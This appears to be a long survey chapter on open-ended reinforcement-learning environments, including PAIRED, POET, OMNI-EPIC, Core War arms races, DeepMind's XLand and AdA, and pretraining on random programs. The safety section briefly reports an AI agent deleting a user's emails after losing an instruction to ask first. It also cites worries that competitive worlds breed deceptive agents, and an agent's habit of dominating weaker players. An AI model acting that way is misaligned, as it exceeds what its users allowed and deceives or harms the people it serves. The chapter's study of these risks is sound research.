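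Dennis and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the learner's worst regret in any world is as small as it can be. At an equilibrium, no network can do better by changing its own behaviour, and the generator and second agent cannot do better by changing together. The learner will then also succeed in every solvable world, provided that some policy can do so and that the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart. But Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several networks learning at once may never reach an equilibrium. In a car racing game described in Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), PAIRED instead often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. Regret was high on these tracks, but they did not challenge the learner much.

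Dennis and colleagues tested learners, which could see only part of the grid at a time, in mazes that people had designed and the learners had never seen. Those trained with PAIRED solved one difficult maze, called Labyrinth, in 40% of attempts and another in 18%. Learners whose generator simply tried to make them fail solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved the other, and learners trained on random grids solved neither. Success on these mazes is better evidence than success on fresh samples from a generator, since random placement would hardly ever produce such mazes. Still, the test mazes had the same squares and walls as the training worlds, and the PAIRED learners failed most of the time.

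### Choosing old levels instead of inventing new ones

Prioritised level replay, one of the methods in Jiang's thesis, keeps a list of the levels an agent has already played instead of training a generator. Before each attempt, it either draws a new level at random or returns to an old one, favouring those where the agent seems to have most left to learn.

One measure of how much the agent can still learn from a level is how badly it predicts its own reward there. If it expects 8 points and gets 2, or the other way round, it has probably not understood the level yet. Replaying a level whose reward it predicts accurately will not teach it much. The method also favours levels the agent has not played for a while, because their scores go out of date as the agent improves.

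Jiang tested this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents usually do better on levels they trained on than on new ones. Prioritised replay significantly reduced this gap in 7 of the games, and in 10 when combined with a technique that alters the images during training. An earlier curriculum method significantly reduced it in only 2.

Prediction error can be misleading, though. If a level's outcome depends on luck, the agent will keep making errors after it has learned everything it can, like someone trying to predict the static on a television screen.

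Selecting from randomly generated levels can compete with designing them. In the racing game, a version of replay picked out random tracks that looked more like real racing circuits than PAIRED's tracks did. However, Jiang notes that useful levels become rarer in random samples as the space of possible levels grows. His later method, ACCEL, therefore makes small edits to levels with high regret and keeps the edited levels whose regret is also high. It combines POET's mutations with PAIRED's regret measure, and has turned very simple starting levels into complicated mazes and terrain.

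### Clune's argument for AI that generates AI

Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, sees such systems as part of a much larger project to build an "AI-generating algorithm", which would produce general AI by itself. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argues that researchers should shift a substantial share of their effort to this project, though he thinks the usual manual approach, in which people design the parts and put them together, is worth pursuing too. The algorithm would learn the network's structure, its learning rules and its training environments, all of which people now mostly design. He considers the environments the hardest of the three and the least studied.

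Clune supports this partly with the history of the field. Computer vision researchers spent decades writing detectors for edges and textures by hand, until networks that learned their own features overtook these detectors from about 2012. He expects learned components to replace hand-designed ones in the rest of machine learning too. Researchers taking the manual approach would also have to find what may be hundreds of components and make them work together, which he thinks few people plan for.

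Clune's other main argument is that evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced general intelligence once. This shows that the approach can work, but Ngo's selection effect applies here too, because we would observe this success however rare it was. Evolution also needed a planet and billions of years. Clune predicts that researchers will find out what environments contributed and save many orders of magnitude of computation, but he has no measurement to support this. He thinks his approach is more likely than the manual one to produce general intelligence first, though he is highly uncertain.

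Clune calls the project a bet on simulated worlds. He thinks general AI could arise entirely inside them, and that it would need no special preparation for reality because it would quickly learn about our world by itself.

### The edge of the designer's space

POET can only change the five settings its designers gave it, so however long it runs, it will never produce a door, a swimming course or a game of chess. Clune makes this objection to his own system. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, also describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity and optimisation. PAIRED has a fixed set of options too, since its maze generator can only place the agent, the goal and blocks. So does XLand's task generator, although its space of tasks is far larger. Jiang and colleagues see this limit in any fixed simulator.

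Clune calls a way of describing environments "Darwin Complete" if it can express every possible environment. His candidate is a generative teaching network, a neural network that outputs training data for another network. In an early experiment, one produced images from which a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the student learned four times faster from them than from real digits.

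The experimenters adjusted the teaching network according to how well its students did on real digits. Information about real handwriting therefore reached the student, even though the teacher's images did not look like handwriting. Whether a training world is cut off from real-world knowledge thus depends on how designers tune it as well as on what it contains.

A space that includes every possible world includes an enormous number of useless ones. Clune's tentative solution is to reward a new world if agents from earlier worlds learn it faster than beginners do, but still have something to learn there. The first condition favours worlds with shared structure, and the second rules out worlds that are too easy or too hard. He offered this as a starting point for experiments and expected it to need a lot of work.

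### Language models as designers

Most tasks of the right difficulty are still pointless. For example, a robot could keep learning to kick a ball into a goal from slightly different positions indefinitely. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to identify interesting tasks, on the theory that the model has learned from human writing what people find worthwhile. This worked better than choosing tasks uniformly at random or choosing only by how fast the agent was improving.

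In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model invents the tasks as well. The model receives a few related tasks from an archive, including failures, and describes a new one in words. It then writes the program for the simulated world and the reward, with up to five attempts to fix code that does not run. A second check discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, usually starting from what another robot learned on a similar task. The result goes into the archive and the cycle starts again.

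In one short run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed at 6. After they learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system gave them a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. In a longer run without any robot training, the system started with three tasks, none with moving objects, and went on to create tasks with levers, buttons and moving obstacles.

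Some of the measurements need caution. The program determined automatically whether a robot had succeeded, and 50 human judges agreed with it only 72.7% of the time. One measure of progress also counted only tasks that a language model rated as interesting, so the system was partly evaluating itself. As in the POET work, Faldor and colleagues trained specialists and did not test whether the robots became more general.

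OMNI-EPIC can describe far more worlds than POET, but it is also limited, because all its tasks must run in one physics simulator. Faldor and colleagues suggest letting the model change the simulator or write a new one, which would in principle allow any world a computer can run. In *Octax* (2025), a language model instead writes small arcade games and corrects them until they compile. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also generates environments as code, and reports better performance on a difficult benchmark. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eurekaverse, a system whose generated courses taught parkour skills that then worked on a real robot. However, training a robot for the physical world requires a simulator that resembles it.

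The drawback is that this brings human knowledge back into training. OMNI-EPIC's robot reads no text, but it trains among bridges, balls and buttons because a model trained on the internet generated them. This human influence probably helps capability, since it steers training towards things people care about. It also weakens the robot's isolation from human knowledge, though much less than training on the text itself would. Faldor and colleagues hope that a growing archive could lead the model well beyond what people have written, but they have not tested this.

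### Digital Red Queen: programs at war

Opponents can supply endless problems without anybody designing new worlds, because each improvement by one side is a new problem for the other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Core War, a programming game from 1984. The players are short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of typically 8,000 cells. Any cell can be treated as an instruction or as data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents or itself. A warrior dies when it tries to execute an invalid instruction, which an opponent may have planted. Core War can in principle run any computation, and its rules have no content from the real world.

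In each round, the system evolves a new warrior to beat all previous champions together. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model from 2025, writes new warriors and rewrites existing ones. A method called MAP-Elites sorts them by how much memory they use and how many parallel processes they start, and keeps the best of each type. This preserves odd designs that may be useful later. When Kumar and colleagues removed the sorting, the results got worse.

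The score rewards both survival and killing. At each of T time steps, the warriors still alive share N/T points, where N is the number that started. With two warriors and 100 steps, a warrior that dies after 40 steps gets 0.4 points. The survivor also gets 0.4 for those steps, plus 1.2 for the 60 steps it runs alone, for a total of 1.6.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved one warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without evolution, a warrior from the language model beat 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of them, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9%, because each had adapted to one opponent.

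They then ran the full multi-round system 96 times, starting from different human-written warriors, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors. Champions from later rounds did better on average, even though the system never trained them against that set. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written ones. Keeping ten rounds of past opponents instead of one also reduced the number of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77%.

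The arms race inside this abstract world made the warriors more general, but only at Core War. The language model that wrote them did not improve, because its weights never changed. Its training on human data probably mattered. Kumar and colleagues say that random mutations could replace the model, but that most random changes produce programs that do not work, and that a model's prior knowledge can speed up such a search by orders of magnitude.

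They also call the game a safe place to study arms races, because its programs can run only on an artificial machine. This isolates the warriors' channels well, but it doesn't contain the method, which the same paper suggests using to discover real cybersecurity exploits and defences.

### Are open-ended systems harder to predict?

The designer of a chess program knows what it is for, but the designer of a system that invents its own problems chooses only the conditions under which it develops. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, describe this as a tension between creativity and control. They distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue, all of which can differ. For example, evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, and humans feel hunger and sexual desire because these once served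 reproduction, but they now use birth control.

Ecoffet and colleagues do not treat every such divergence as a failure, arguing that much of what people value, including justice and art, came from humans going beyond what evolution rewarded. But they do not guarantee that an artificial agent would go beyond its incentives in a direction we would like. Clune worries that worlds built on ruthless competition might produce violent or deceptive agents, and that somebody might build such worlds anyway if they were the fastest route to general AI. He also thinks progress could come suddenly, once the right components are combined with enough computation, though he considered this unlikely to happen soon.

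Sheth, Wehner and colleagues go further in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025), calling open-ended systems intrinsically unpredictable. They derive this from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which an observer who has stopped learning will keep being surprised. A safety test passed today may therefore be a poor guide to what the system produces next year.

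The conclusion about testing seems right, but "intrinsically unpredictable" is too strong. The same definition requires that an observer who keeps studying the system gets better at predicting it, so the argument supports continuous monitoring rather than a single test. Failing to predict an artifact is also different from failing to predict harm. A chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, but can be fairly sure of losing and equally sure that the program will only play chess. Sheth and colleagues mention an AI agent that deleted a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first. This is a good example of a constraint failing during a long task, but that agent had access to a real inbox, and a walker in POET has no such access.

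Ecoffet and colleagues left open whether open-ended systems have regularities that a designer could use. Breeders made foxes tame in about 30 generations, which suggests that directed selection can work. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads failed to control it and caused an ecological disaster. Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running a search for a while, splitting it into copies with different random choices, and seeing how far the copies drift apart.

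Digital Red Queen comes close to this, except that its runs had different starting points. The champions' code stayed as varied as before, but their results against human opponents became more alike from run to run. So at least in Core War, somebody could predict roughly how well a warrior would perform without knowing how it would be written. A simple statistical model could also explain about 46% of the variation in how many opponents a warrior could handle from its code alone, without running a battle. The convergence in results was weak and only showed up across many runs. It also made the system less open-ended, because new warriors behaved more and more like earlier ones.

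## XLand: agents raised on generated three-dimensional games

POET produced a collection of specialists, each trained for one obstacle course. In 2021 DeepMind tried to train a single agent to play games it had never seen. Its earlier program AlphaZero had mastered chess, shogi and Go without studying human play, but DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) points out that it had to train separately for each game. The new agent trained on hundreds of thousands of games, which a program generated in a simulated space called XLand.

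*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account of XLand. The agent learned without any examples of human play, and XLand contains no recordings of the real world. But XLand still includes assumptions about reality, since it has gravity, solid objects, ramps and changing light, and DeepMind says it is "meant to simulate the physical world".

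### Worlds, goals and other players

Each task in XLand combines a world, a goal for every player, and the players themselves.

The program makes a world by filling a grid with tiles, which are either ramps or floors at one of six heights. It picks a square, gives it a tile, rules out any neighboring tiles that would no longer fit, and repeats this until the grid is full. It then scatters cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs in black, purple and yellow. A nine-by-nine grid has more than 10^16 usable layouts. Each player also carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other tags an object or a player, which removes it for three seconds and then puts it back where it started.

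The program builds goals from four relations: being near something, being on it, seeing it and holding it. Applying these to particular objects, floors and players gives 212 basic conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent". The program joins conditions with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player might be able to meet a goal either by holding a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or by being near the yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes at normal speed, and a player earns one point for every step in which its goal is true.

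Familiar games fit into this scheme. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the opponent, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the opponent's sight. In capture the flag, each player has to bring a cube to the floor of its own base.

Stooke and colleagues calculate that there are more than 10^37 possible two-player games. That figure overstates the variety, because a copy of a game with purple in place of yellow counts as a new game.

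The researchers also wanted to control the mix of competition and cooperation, so they needed a measure of how competitive a game is. Of all the situations in which at least one player scores, competitiveness is the share in which another player does not. Suppose one player wants to hold the yellow sphere and the other wants to be near the yellow pyramid. Each condition can be true or false, which gives four combinations. Neither player scores in one, both score in another, and exactly one scores in the remaining two, so the competitiveness is 2/3. In hide and seek it is 1, since exactly one player scores at any moment. Random combinations of conditions almost never produce a fully competitive game, so the program starts from a random game and edits it until it is close to the target competitiveness.

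The other players are also programs. Some stand still, some act at random, and others are agents from earlier in training. Their behaviour can change what a good player should do. If the goal is to hold either a purple or a yellow sphere, and the opponent runs off with the purple one, the agent should go for the yellow. If the opponent tags players on sight, the agent may do better to hide first.

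### What the agent sees

At each step the agent receives a 96-by-72-pixel colour picture from its own point of view, along with a few numbers about its movement, its last action and anything it is holding. It knows its own goal but not the other agents' goals. It never sees its score while playing, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

According to DeepMind's paper, the agent never reads a sentence; it receives its goal as a table of codes listing the conditions and whether each has to be true or false. DeepMind's statement that players receive "a text description of their goal" is therefore misleading. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, a 2021 explainer by the blogger 1a3orn, warns that readers who think of these codes as language will easily overestimate the result. The codes do help isolate the agent from human knowledge, because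 no human text enters the training.

Part of the network is designed to handle goals containing the word "or". For each alternative in the goal, it estimates how many points the agent would earn by pursuing only that alternative, and training pushes the agent towards the most promising one. In one test, the agent could score by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or next to a yellow sphere. It set off with the pyramid towards the floor, saw the sphere, and took the pyramid there instead. In a sense the agent changed its mind, but the designers had built in the mechanism for comparing alternatives.

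During training, the network had to predict which of the conditions in its goal were currently true, and the simulator supplied the correct answers.

### Choosing tasks and replacing agents

Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent. Before training on a task, the agent therefore plays it ten times, and a player that acts at random also plays it ten times. The task goes into training only if it passes three checks:

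- The agent does not already score highly on it most of the time.
- The agent usually does better than the random player.
- The random player does badly.

The second check removes tasks that the agent cannot yet affect, and the third removes tasks that anyone could do by accident. For example, the thresholds might exclude any task on which the random player averages 5 points or more, or on which the agent ever scores above 450. These thresholds resemble POET's score limits and serve roughly the same purpose as regret in PAIRED, but unlike POET's, they change during training. Several agents learn side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent is clearly better than another, a copy of it with slightly altered settings replaces the weaker one.

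Improvement eventually slows, so Stooke and colleagues trained five successive generations of agents. Each generation began with random weights. From the second generation on, agents spent their first 4 billion steps partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joined the pool of opponents.

In the first two generations, an agent earned a point for making its goal true, then another for making it false again, and so on. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that has reached its goal risks losing points if it touches anything, which discourages it from exploring. With the alternating reward, agents learned to change things. Later generations returned to the ordinary reward and learned to keep their goals true.

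With the task filter and the alternating reward, new agents scored at least once on 84% of test tasks after 16 billion steps. When both were removed, along with a related adjustment to how future rewards count, the agents learned nothing useful. In a later stage of training, removing only the filter cut the score on hard games by about 65%. The agents' progress evidently depended heavily on which worlds they trained on, and not only on how many were generated.

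According to DeepMind, each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, for a total of 3.4 million distinct tasks. Each agent took 200 billion steps, equivalent to roughly 845 years of play at normal speed.

### Measuring progress without a single score

An average score would be a poor measure of such an agent. A perfect player might earn 850 points on one task but only 50 on another where the goal takes a long time to reach, so the average would mostly reflect the tasks where high scores are possible. It could also hide complete failure on a minority of tasks.

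Stooke and colleagues divided an agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best achievable score, which they took from the strongest mixture of agents trained so far. They then sorted the results from worst to best. The 10th percentile is the agent's score near the bottom of its range, and the 50th is its median. One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at every percentile from 0 to 50 and higher at one or more.

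Suppose agent A gets a perfect score on four games out of ten and zero on the other six, while agent B gets 30% on all ten. A has the higher average, at 40%. But every percentile up to the median is 0% for A and 30% for B, so B counts as the better agent under this measure, which is designed to favour breadth.

The main test used 1,678 combinations of world and game, each with seven different sets of co-players. None of the games or worlds appeared in training, and the researchers also excluded training games that matched a test game after a change of colours. They expressed scores as percentages of an estimated best score for each task. These estimates came from a fixed set of older agents, so a newer agent could exceed 100%. After two generations, the best agent scored at least once on 91% of the tasks, but its 10th percentile score was only 23%. The final agent scored at least once on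 95% of the tasks, with a 10th percentile score of 82% and a median of 112%.

The agent never scored on 5% of the test tasks, but these were impossible even for a person. Most of them required an opponent to hold an object or stand on a certain floor, and the player had no way to make it do so. The claim that the agent scored on every solvable task in the test is based on this finding. The percentiles are stronger evidence, because a player counts as having scored on a task if its goal is true for only one step out of 900.

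### Results on games that people designed

The researchers designed another 42 tasks by hand, many of which the generator could produce only very rarely or not at all. The final agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900 points on them.

In capture the flag, the best agent of the fourth generation could find the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way home. The fifth-generation agent usually made it back. In hide and seek, it ran from the seeker and put a ramp between them when it was hiding, and followed close behind the hider to keep it in sight when it was seeking. It had not trained on this combination of goals, but it had often played games in which its own goal was to see the other player while that player had a different goal.

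Another task put a purple pyramid on a ledge with no ramp leading up to it, a situation the generator never produces. The agent looked around for a ramp and then began throwing objects. A slab landed with one end on the ledge. The agent froze it there, walked up it and reached the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may have been just a habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. The skill was also unreliable, since the agent never scored on a similar climbing task.

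The agent behaved the same way in a puzzle with three cubes. The purple cube had to be near both the black and the yellow, but those two could not be near each other. The solution is a row with purple in the middle. The agent rearranged the cubes for most of a minute until they happened to satisfy the goal, looked at them, and left them alone. It recognised the solution without seeing the score, though it had not worked it out in advance. Recognising success in a new situation is useful in any world where an agent can try things with little effort or risk.

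The agent never scored on six of the 42 tasks:

- **Find Cube With Teaser:** reach a cube that is visible from the start but has no direct route to it.
- **Make Follow Easy:** lead a player who follows the agent to a floor of a certain colour.
- **Make Follow Hard:** do the same with a smaller and higher floor.
- **Sheep Herder:** make another player stand near certain objects.
- **Tool Use Climb 1:** use objects to get up to a higher floor.
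- **Tool Use Gap 2:** get across a wide gap in the floor.

Three of these require the agent to influence another player. The agent can't see that player's goal, so it would have to try different actions and watch how the player responds. It experimented with objects in this way, but not with players.

The agent failed in a more worrying way on the gap tasks, where it fell into the chasm and could not get out. The generator had never made a place without an exit, so no mistake in training had been permanent, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent behaves as if it cannot get trapped. An agent can thus learn something false from what the designers of an invented world leave out, which matters because many mistakes outside a simulation cannot be undone.

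The agent also developed social habits that nobody had chosen. In a version of chicken, a game where each player can give way or try to dominate, it became more cooperative towards copies of itself as training went on, but tended to dominate much earlier and weaker versions of itself. It had not trained on this game or against those versions. A plausible reason is that cooperation only works if both players are capable of it. Even so, a tendency to dominate weaker players would be bad in an agent that deals with people.

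### A head start on new tasks

The researchers also tested whether the agent's general training helped it learn. They trained it for 100 million more steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-made tasks, and trained new agents from scratch for the same number of steps. The new agents averaged 9% of the 900-point maximum and never scored on most of the tasks. The original agent averaged 39% before the extra training and 77% after it. It also learned Make Follow Easy, one of the six tasks it had failed.

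This is real transfer, and it would be valuable to anyone who needed many agents for tasks of this type. But the experienced agent had already taken 200 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as the new agents received, so the result does not show that training from scratch would fail if it went on longer. Because the simulation ran many copies of the game at high speed, the 30 minutes of training contained a hundred million steps, or about five months of continuous play, whereas a person would learn to lead a follower across a room in a few minutes.

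### AdA: learning within minutes

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team addressed this slowness in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its agent, AdA, attempts the same task several times in a row. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, so it can use what it found out earlier. Its weights stay fixed, so any improvement between attempts is in-context learning, which comes from what the agent remembers.

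The team also extended XLand with rules that change objects under certain conditions. For example, when a black pyramid touches a purple cube, both may disappear and a new object may take their place. The agent often doesn't know these rules in advance, so it has to try combinations, notice what happens, and quickly repeat the useful ones in the next attempt. This is a harder test than the original XLand, where the agent knew its goal and objects always behaved the same way.

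On held-out tasks designed by people, AdA improved about as fast as human players did, over a handful of attempts that took a few minutes in total. It did so after an enormous amount of training, just as a person brings years of experience to a new video game.

AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and longer memories helped. Among transformers with 6 million to 265 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, the larger ones adapted better. Increasing the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also raised scores. Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, with a filter or with prioritised level replay, worked better than picking them at random. Large networks were hard to train from scratch and benefited from first imitating a smaller trained agent. Language models also improve with more parameters and more varied data,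 but AdA's data came entirely from a generator.

### Was this already general intelligence?

Some readers thought XLand had settled whether such training could produce general intelligence. In *DeepMind*, a post about the 2021 announcement, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compared the agent to GPT-1, the first and weakest of OpenAI's GPT language models. He regarded it as a proof of concept and expected a couple more papers and much more computation to produce the equivalent of GPT-3 for agents that pursue goals. In the later discussion, he argued that the XLand agents were already artificial general intelligence, though a very poor kind. He said they could handle a wide range of tasks, though far fewer than a person can, but not especially well.

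Other readers replied that the range was narrower than it looked. The laws of physics never changed, so the agent had practised under them billions of times before any test. Its goals also came from a small formal language. For example, a goal could describe only the current moment, so it could not require a player to touch the sphere and then the cube. On this view, the agent had learned general strategies for one class of games.

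Kokotajlo answered that humans and their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that an agent cope with new physical laws. But people learn a great deal that evolution did not prepare them for. A Bronze Age blacksmith, for example, had to learn how metals behave when heated and mixed.

The experiments better support the sceptics. Every test of the XLand agent used the same controls, physics, objects and relations as its training. AdA faced more varied rules, but those also came from one generator, and its tests used the same kinds of object. Jiang and colleagues define generality by comparing agents on a chosen set of tasks, and by that definition both agents were much more general than their predecessors on XLand's tasks. Neither result shows how the agents would do in a different simulator or in an office. Failure there would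 not be surprising, since most other tasks cannot be presented to an agent whose input is a 96-by-72 picture and a table of goal codes.

### Later tests in simpler worlds

XLand needed DeepMind's computers, so later researchers looked for worlds that would allow the same experiments with less computing power. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023), by Alexander Nikulin and colleagues, moved XLand's changeable rules and goals to a flat grid. It has millions of ready-made tasks and can run millions of steps per second on graphics processors. The same group later released *XLand-100B* (2024), a record of agents learning nearly 30,000 of these tasks over 100 billion steps. Common methods for in-context learning struggled with new and varied tasks when trained on these records, which suggests that a large amount of generated experience was not enough by itself to reproduce AdA's success.

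*Kinetix* (2024), by Michael Matthews and colleagues, uses two-dimensional physics. Its generator connects simple shapes with joints, motors and thrusters, and the aim is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping it away from red ones. A task can resemble a walking robot, a grasping arm or a small video game. The researchers trained an agent on tens of millions of generated tasks, favouring those it solved only some of the time. Without further training, the agent could solve some levels designed by people. With additional training, it did much better than agents that started from scratch, and it solved some levels they never solved. These results repeat the main XLand findings in another world. The hand-made levels had the same physics and aim as the generated ones, so they test how well the agent handles varied tasks within one simulator, not whether its skills transfer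 to another.

*OmniRL* (2025), by Fan Wang and colleagues, removes physics from the training tasks, which have no objects, distances or pictures to recognise. The model trained on hundreds of thousands of random Markov decision processes. Each is a table that gives, for every state and action, the probability of moving to each other state and the reward for doing so. In a task with three states, moving from the second to the third might earn 1 point, and the model has to discover this by trying actions and remembering the results.

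The researchers then tested OmniRL on small problems from Gymnasium, a standard collection for reinforcement learning, such as crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. It learned to solve several of them from experience in its memory, with no change to its weights. This is better evidence of transfer than anything from XLand, because the problems did not come from OmniRL's generator and people had designed them for other purposes. The transfer is still modest, since the lake is a grid of a few squares that fits easily into a table of states and actions, while a real setting such as an office would not fit. OmniRL seems to have learned a method of trial and error that works in general for problems small enough to fit in such a table.

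### SIMA 2 and Genie 3: a different route

DeepMind's more recent agents for three-dimensional worlds rely on human data. SIMA 2, introduced in 2025, is built on DeepMind's language model Gemini. It learned partly from recordings of people playing commercial video games. It takes instructions in ordinary language and can carry out tasks in games it has not trained on. It can also practise by itself on tasks that Gemini proposes and scores.

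Genie 3, from the same year, generates worlds for such agents. A user describes a place in words, and the model produces a moving picture of it that a player can explore for a few minutes. No programmer writes the physics, because the model has learned from video how scenes usually look and change. Its worlds therefore contain a great deal of information about the real one, even when they show places that don't exist. DeepMind has placed SIMA 2 in these worlds and found that it could often make sense of them and follow instructions.

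Both systems go beyond a fixed set of objects and goals, which XLand's designers could not do with four relations and a few coloured shapes. They do so by giving up isolation from real-world knowledge. SIMA 2 enters any world with concepts such as a house, a tree or a request for help, which an XLand agent would have to learn after leaving XLand.

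## Cellular automata and random programs as early training data for language models

XLand's agents learned by acting. A language model only has to predict what comes next in a sequence, so its abstract environment can be much simpler. A program prints symbols, and the model predicts each one before seeing it. Researchers have tried this with random programs, the changing grid patterns of cellular automata, and simple exercises such as sorting. In most of these experiments, the model then trains on ordinary text, and researchers test whether the early phase improved it.

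### Solomonoff induction

The theory starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 for predicting any sequence a computer could produce. It considers every program whose output matches the sequence so far, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and combines their predictions of the next symbol. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, write the weight of a sequence x as

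M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), with the sum running over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. The probability that the symbol a comes next is M(xa)/M(x), where xa is the sequence x followed by a.

Suppose a sequence begins 0101, and only two programs print output that starts this way. One is 5 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s forever. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so M(0101) is 9/256. Only the first program continues with 0, so M(01010) is 8/256, and the method gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If the next bit is 1 instead, the first program is ruled out and the method predicts 1s from then on.

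If the shortest program for a sequence is N bits long, Solomonoff induction is guaranteed to make fewer than N wrong predictions and then get everything right, whatever the program computes. But no computer can carry it out, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, including some that run forever without printing anything more.

### Training on the output of random programs

Nobody can calculate M, but drawing samples from it is fairly easy. Tossing a coin for each bit of a program will produce a particular 5-bit program once in 32 attempts and a particular 8-bit program once in 256. In the example above, eight out of nine outputs that start with 0101 will therefore continue with 0. A network trained on many such outputs does best, on average, if it gives 0 a probability of 8/9, the same probability that Solomonoff induction assigns. The network learns these proportions from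 examples, without calculating M, and after training it adapts to a new sequence by in-context learning, as AdA does to a new task.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) uses an old comparison to explain why the output of random computation might resemble real data. A monkey typing at random is more likely to produce Shakespeare's plays on a computer than on a typewriter, because on a computer it only has to type a program that prints them. That program can be shorter than the plays by exploiting patterns in the language. Passing random symbols through a computation can't add information to them, but it can add structure that a model can learn.

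Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the outputs of random programs. The programs used a language of seven instructions, which the researchers designed so that every program they drew would run. Larger networks predicted new outputs better, and transformers trained this way also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Another experiment trained networks on a simpler family of random sources for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformer matched that predictor almost exactly, so a network can learn to weigh many hypotheses at once in the way the theory requires. But the transformers failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, while the LSTM, an older type of network, did much better.

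Bloem used random neural networks in place of random programs. Each one, an LSTM with untrained weights, turned a string of symbols into a new string. Bloem fed many of the outputs into other random networks, so that structure built up over several passes. After training on about 20 million of these strings, a transformer could predict Wikipedia articles, a German book and computer code better than chance, although it had not been trained on any of them. It also beat a simple statistical model that predicts each character from the few before it, and larger transformers did better than smaller ones.

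These results show transfer from an abstract source to human writing, but they are modest because the statistical model is a very weak baseline. Much of the gain probably comes from learning patterns found in almost any data, such as that characters common earlier in a passage tend to stay common. TabPFN, a model for tables, is trained on the same principle, with invented tables instead of strings.

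### What the approximation leaves out

The programs in these experiments are tiny. Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 symbols. They note that a random program could in principle print a chess engine or the works of Shakespeare, but in practice random sampling will never produce one. They prove that a network would approach Solomonoff induction as these limits grew if it could represent the ideal predictor and training found it, but they call these assumptions unrealistic.

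Bloem concedes that calling the method universal is "a slight overstatement". One of his tests repeatedly shows six random bits followed by the same six in reverse. A very short program can generate this, so a truly universal predictor would soon learn the pattern, but Bloem's models did not.

Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a network whose average loss is close to the lowest possible can still predict badly in particular environments. Let η be the gap between the two losses, in bits. The extra prediction error is only about η when averaged over the training distribution of environments, but in a single environment whose shortest program has K bits, it can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant. For η = 0.001 and K = 30, η × 2^K is about a million.

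The reason is that training hardly penalises mistakes in rare situations. If an opening occurs once in a billion training sequences, a network could guess at random for a million steps after it, and its average loss would rise by no more than a thousandth of a bit. But in an environment that always begins with that opening, the network would guess at random every time.

A network could therefore score almost perfectly on fresh random programs and still fail in an environment that matters. Whatever produces human text is presumably far more complicated than a 30-bit program, so the theory doesn't guarantee that such a network will predict text well. The Legg-Hutter score has the same weakness. Li and Teng also show that the extra error stays manageable if no environment is much more common in use than it was in training. This is a reason to generate extra training examples of the kinds of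 task people care about.

Designers can change how programs are drawn without giving up the theory. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that almost any way of drawing programs remains universal as long as every program has some chance of being drawn. In their own programming language, a better way of drawing programs produced 137 times as many interesting ones. They point out that ordinary text has a large advantage here, because people wrote it and it already matches what people want done.

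### Letting a network choose the programs

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) train two networks together from random weights in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. A generator writes short programs, a computer runs them, and a learner predicts their output. The generator earns reward for programs the learner learns from, much as PAIRED's generator earns reward for mazes just beyond its learner's ability.

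They first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a generator can exploit this by adding random bytes, which are unpredictable but teach the learner nothing. They chose instead to reward programs whose sequences would push the learner's weights in the same direction that the weights have moved over the second half of training so far. Sequences the learner has mastered barely push the weights, and noise pushes them in unrelated directions, so both earn little.

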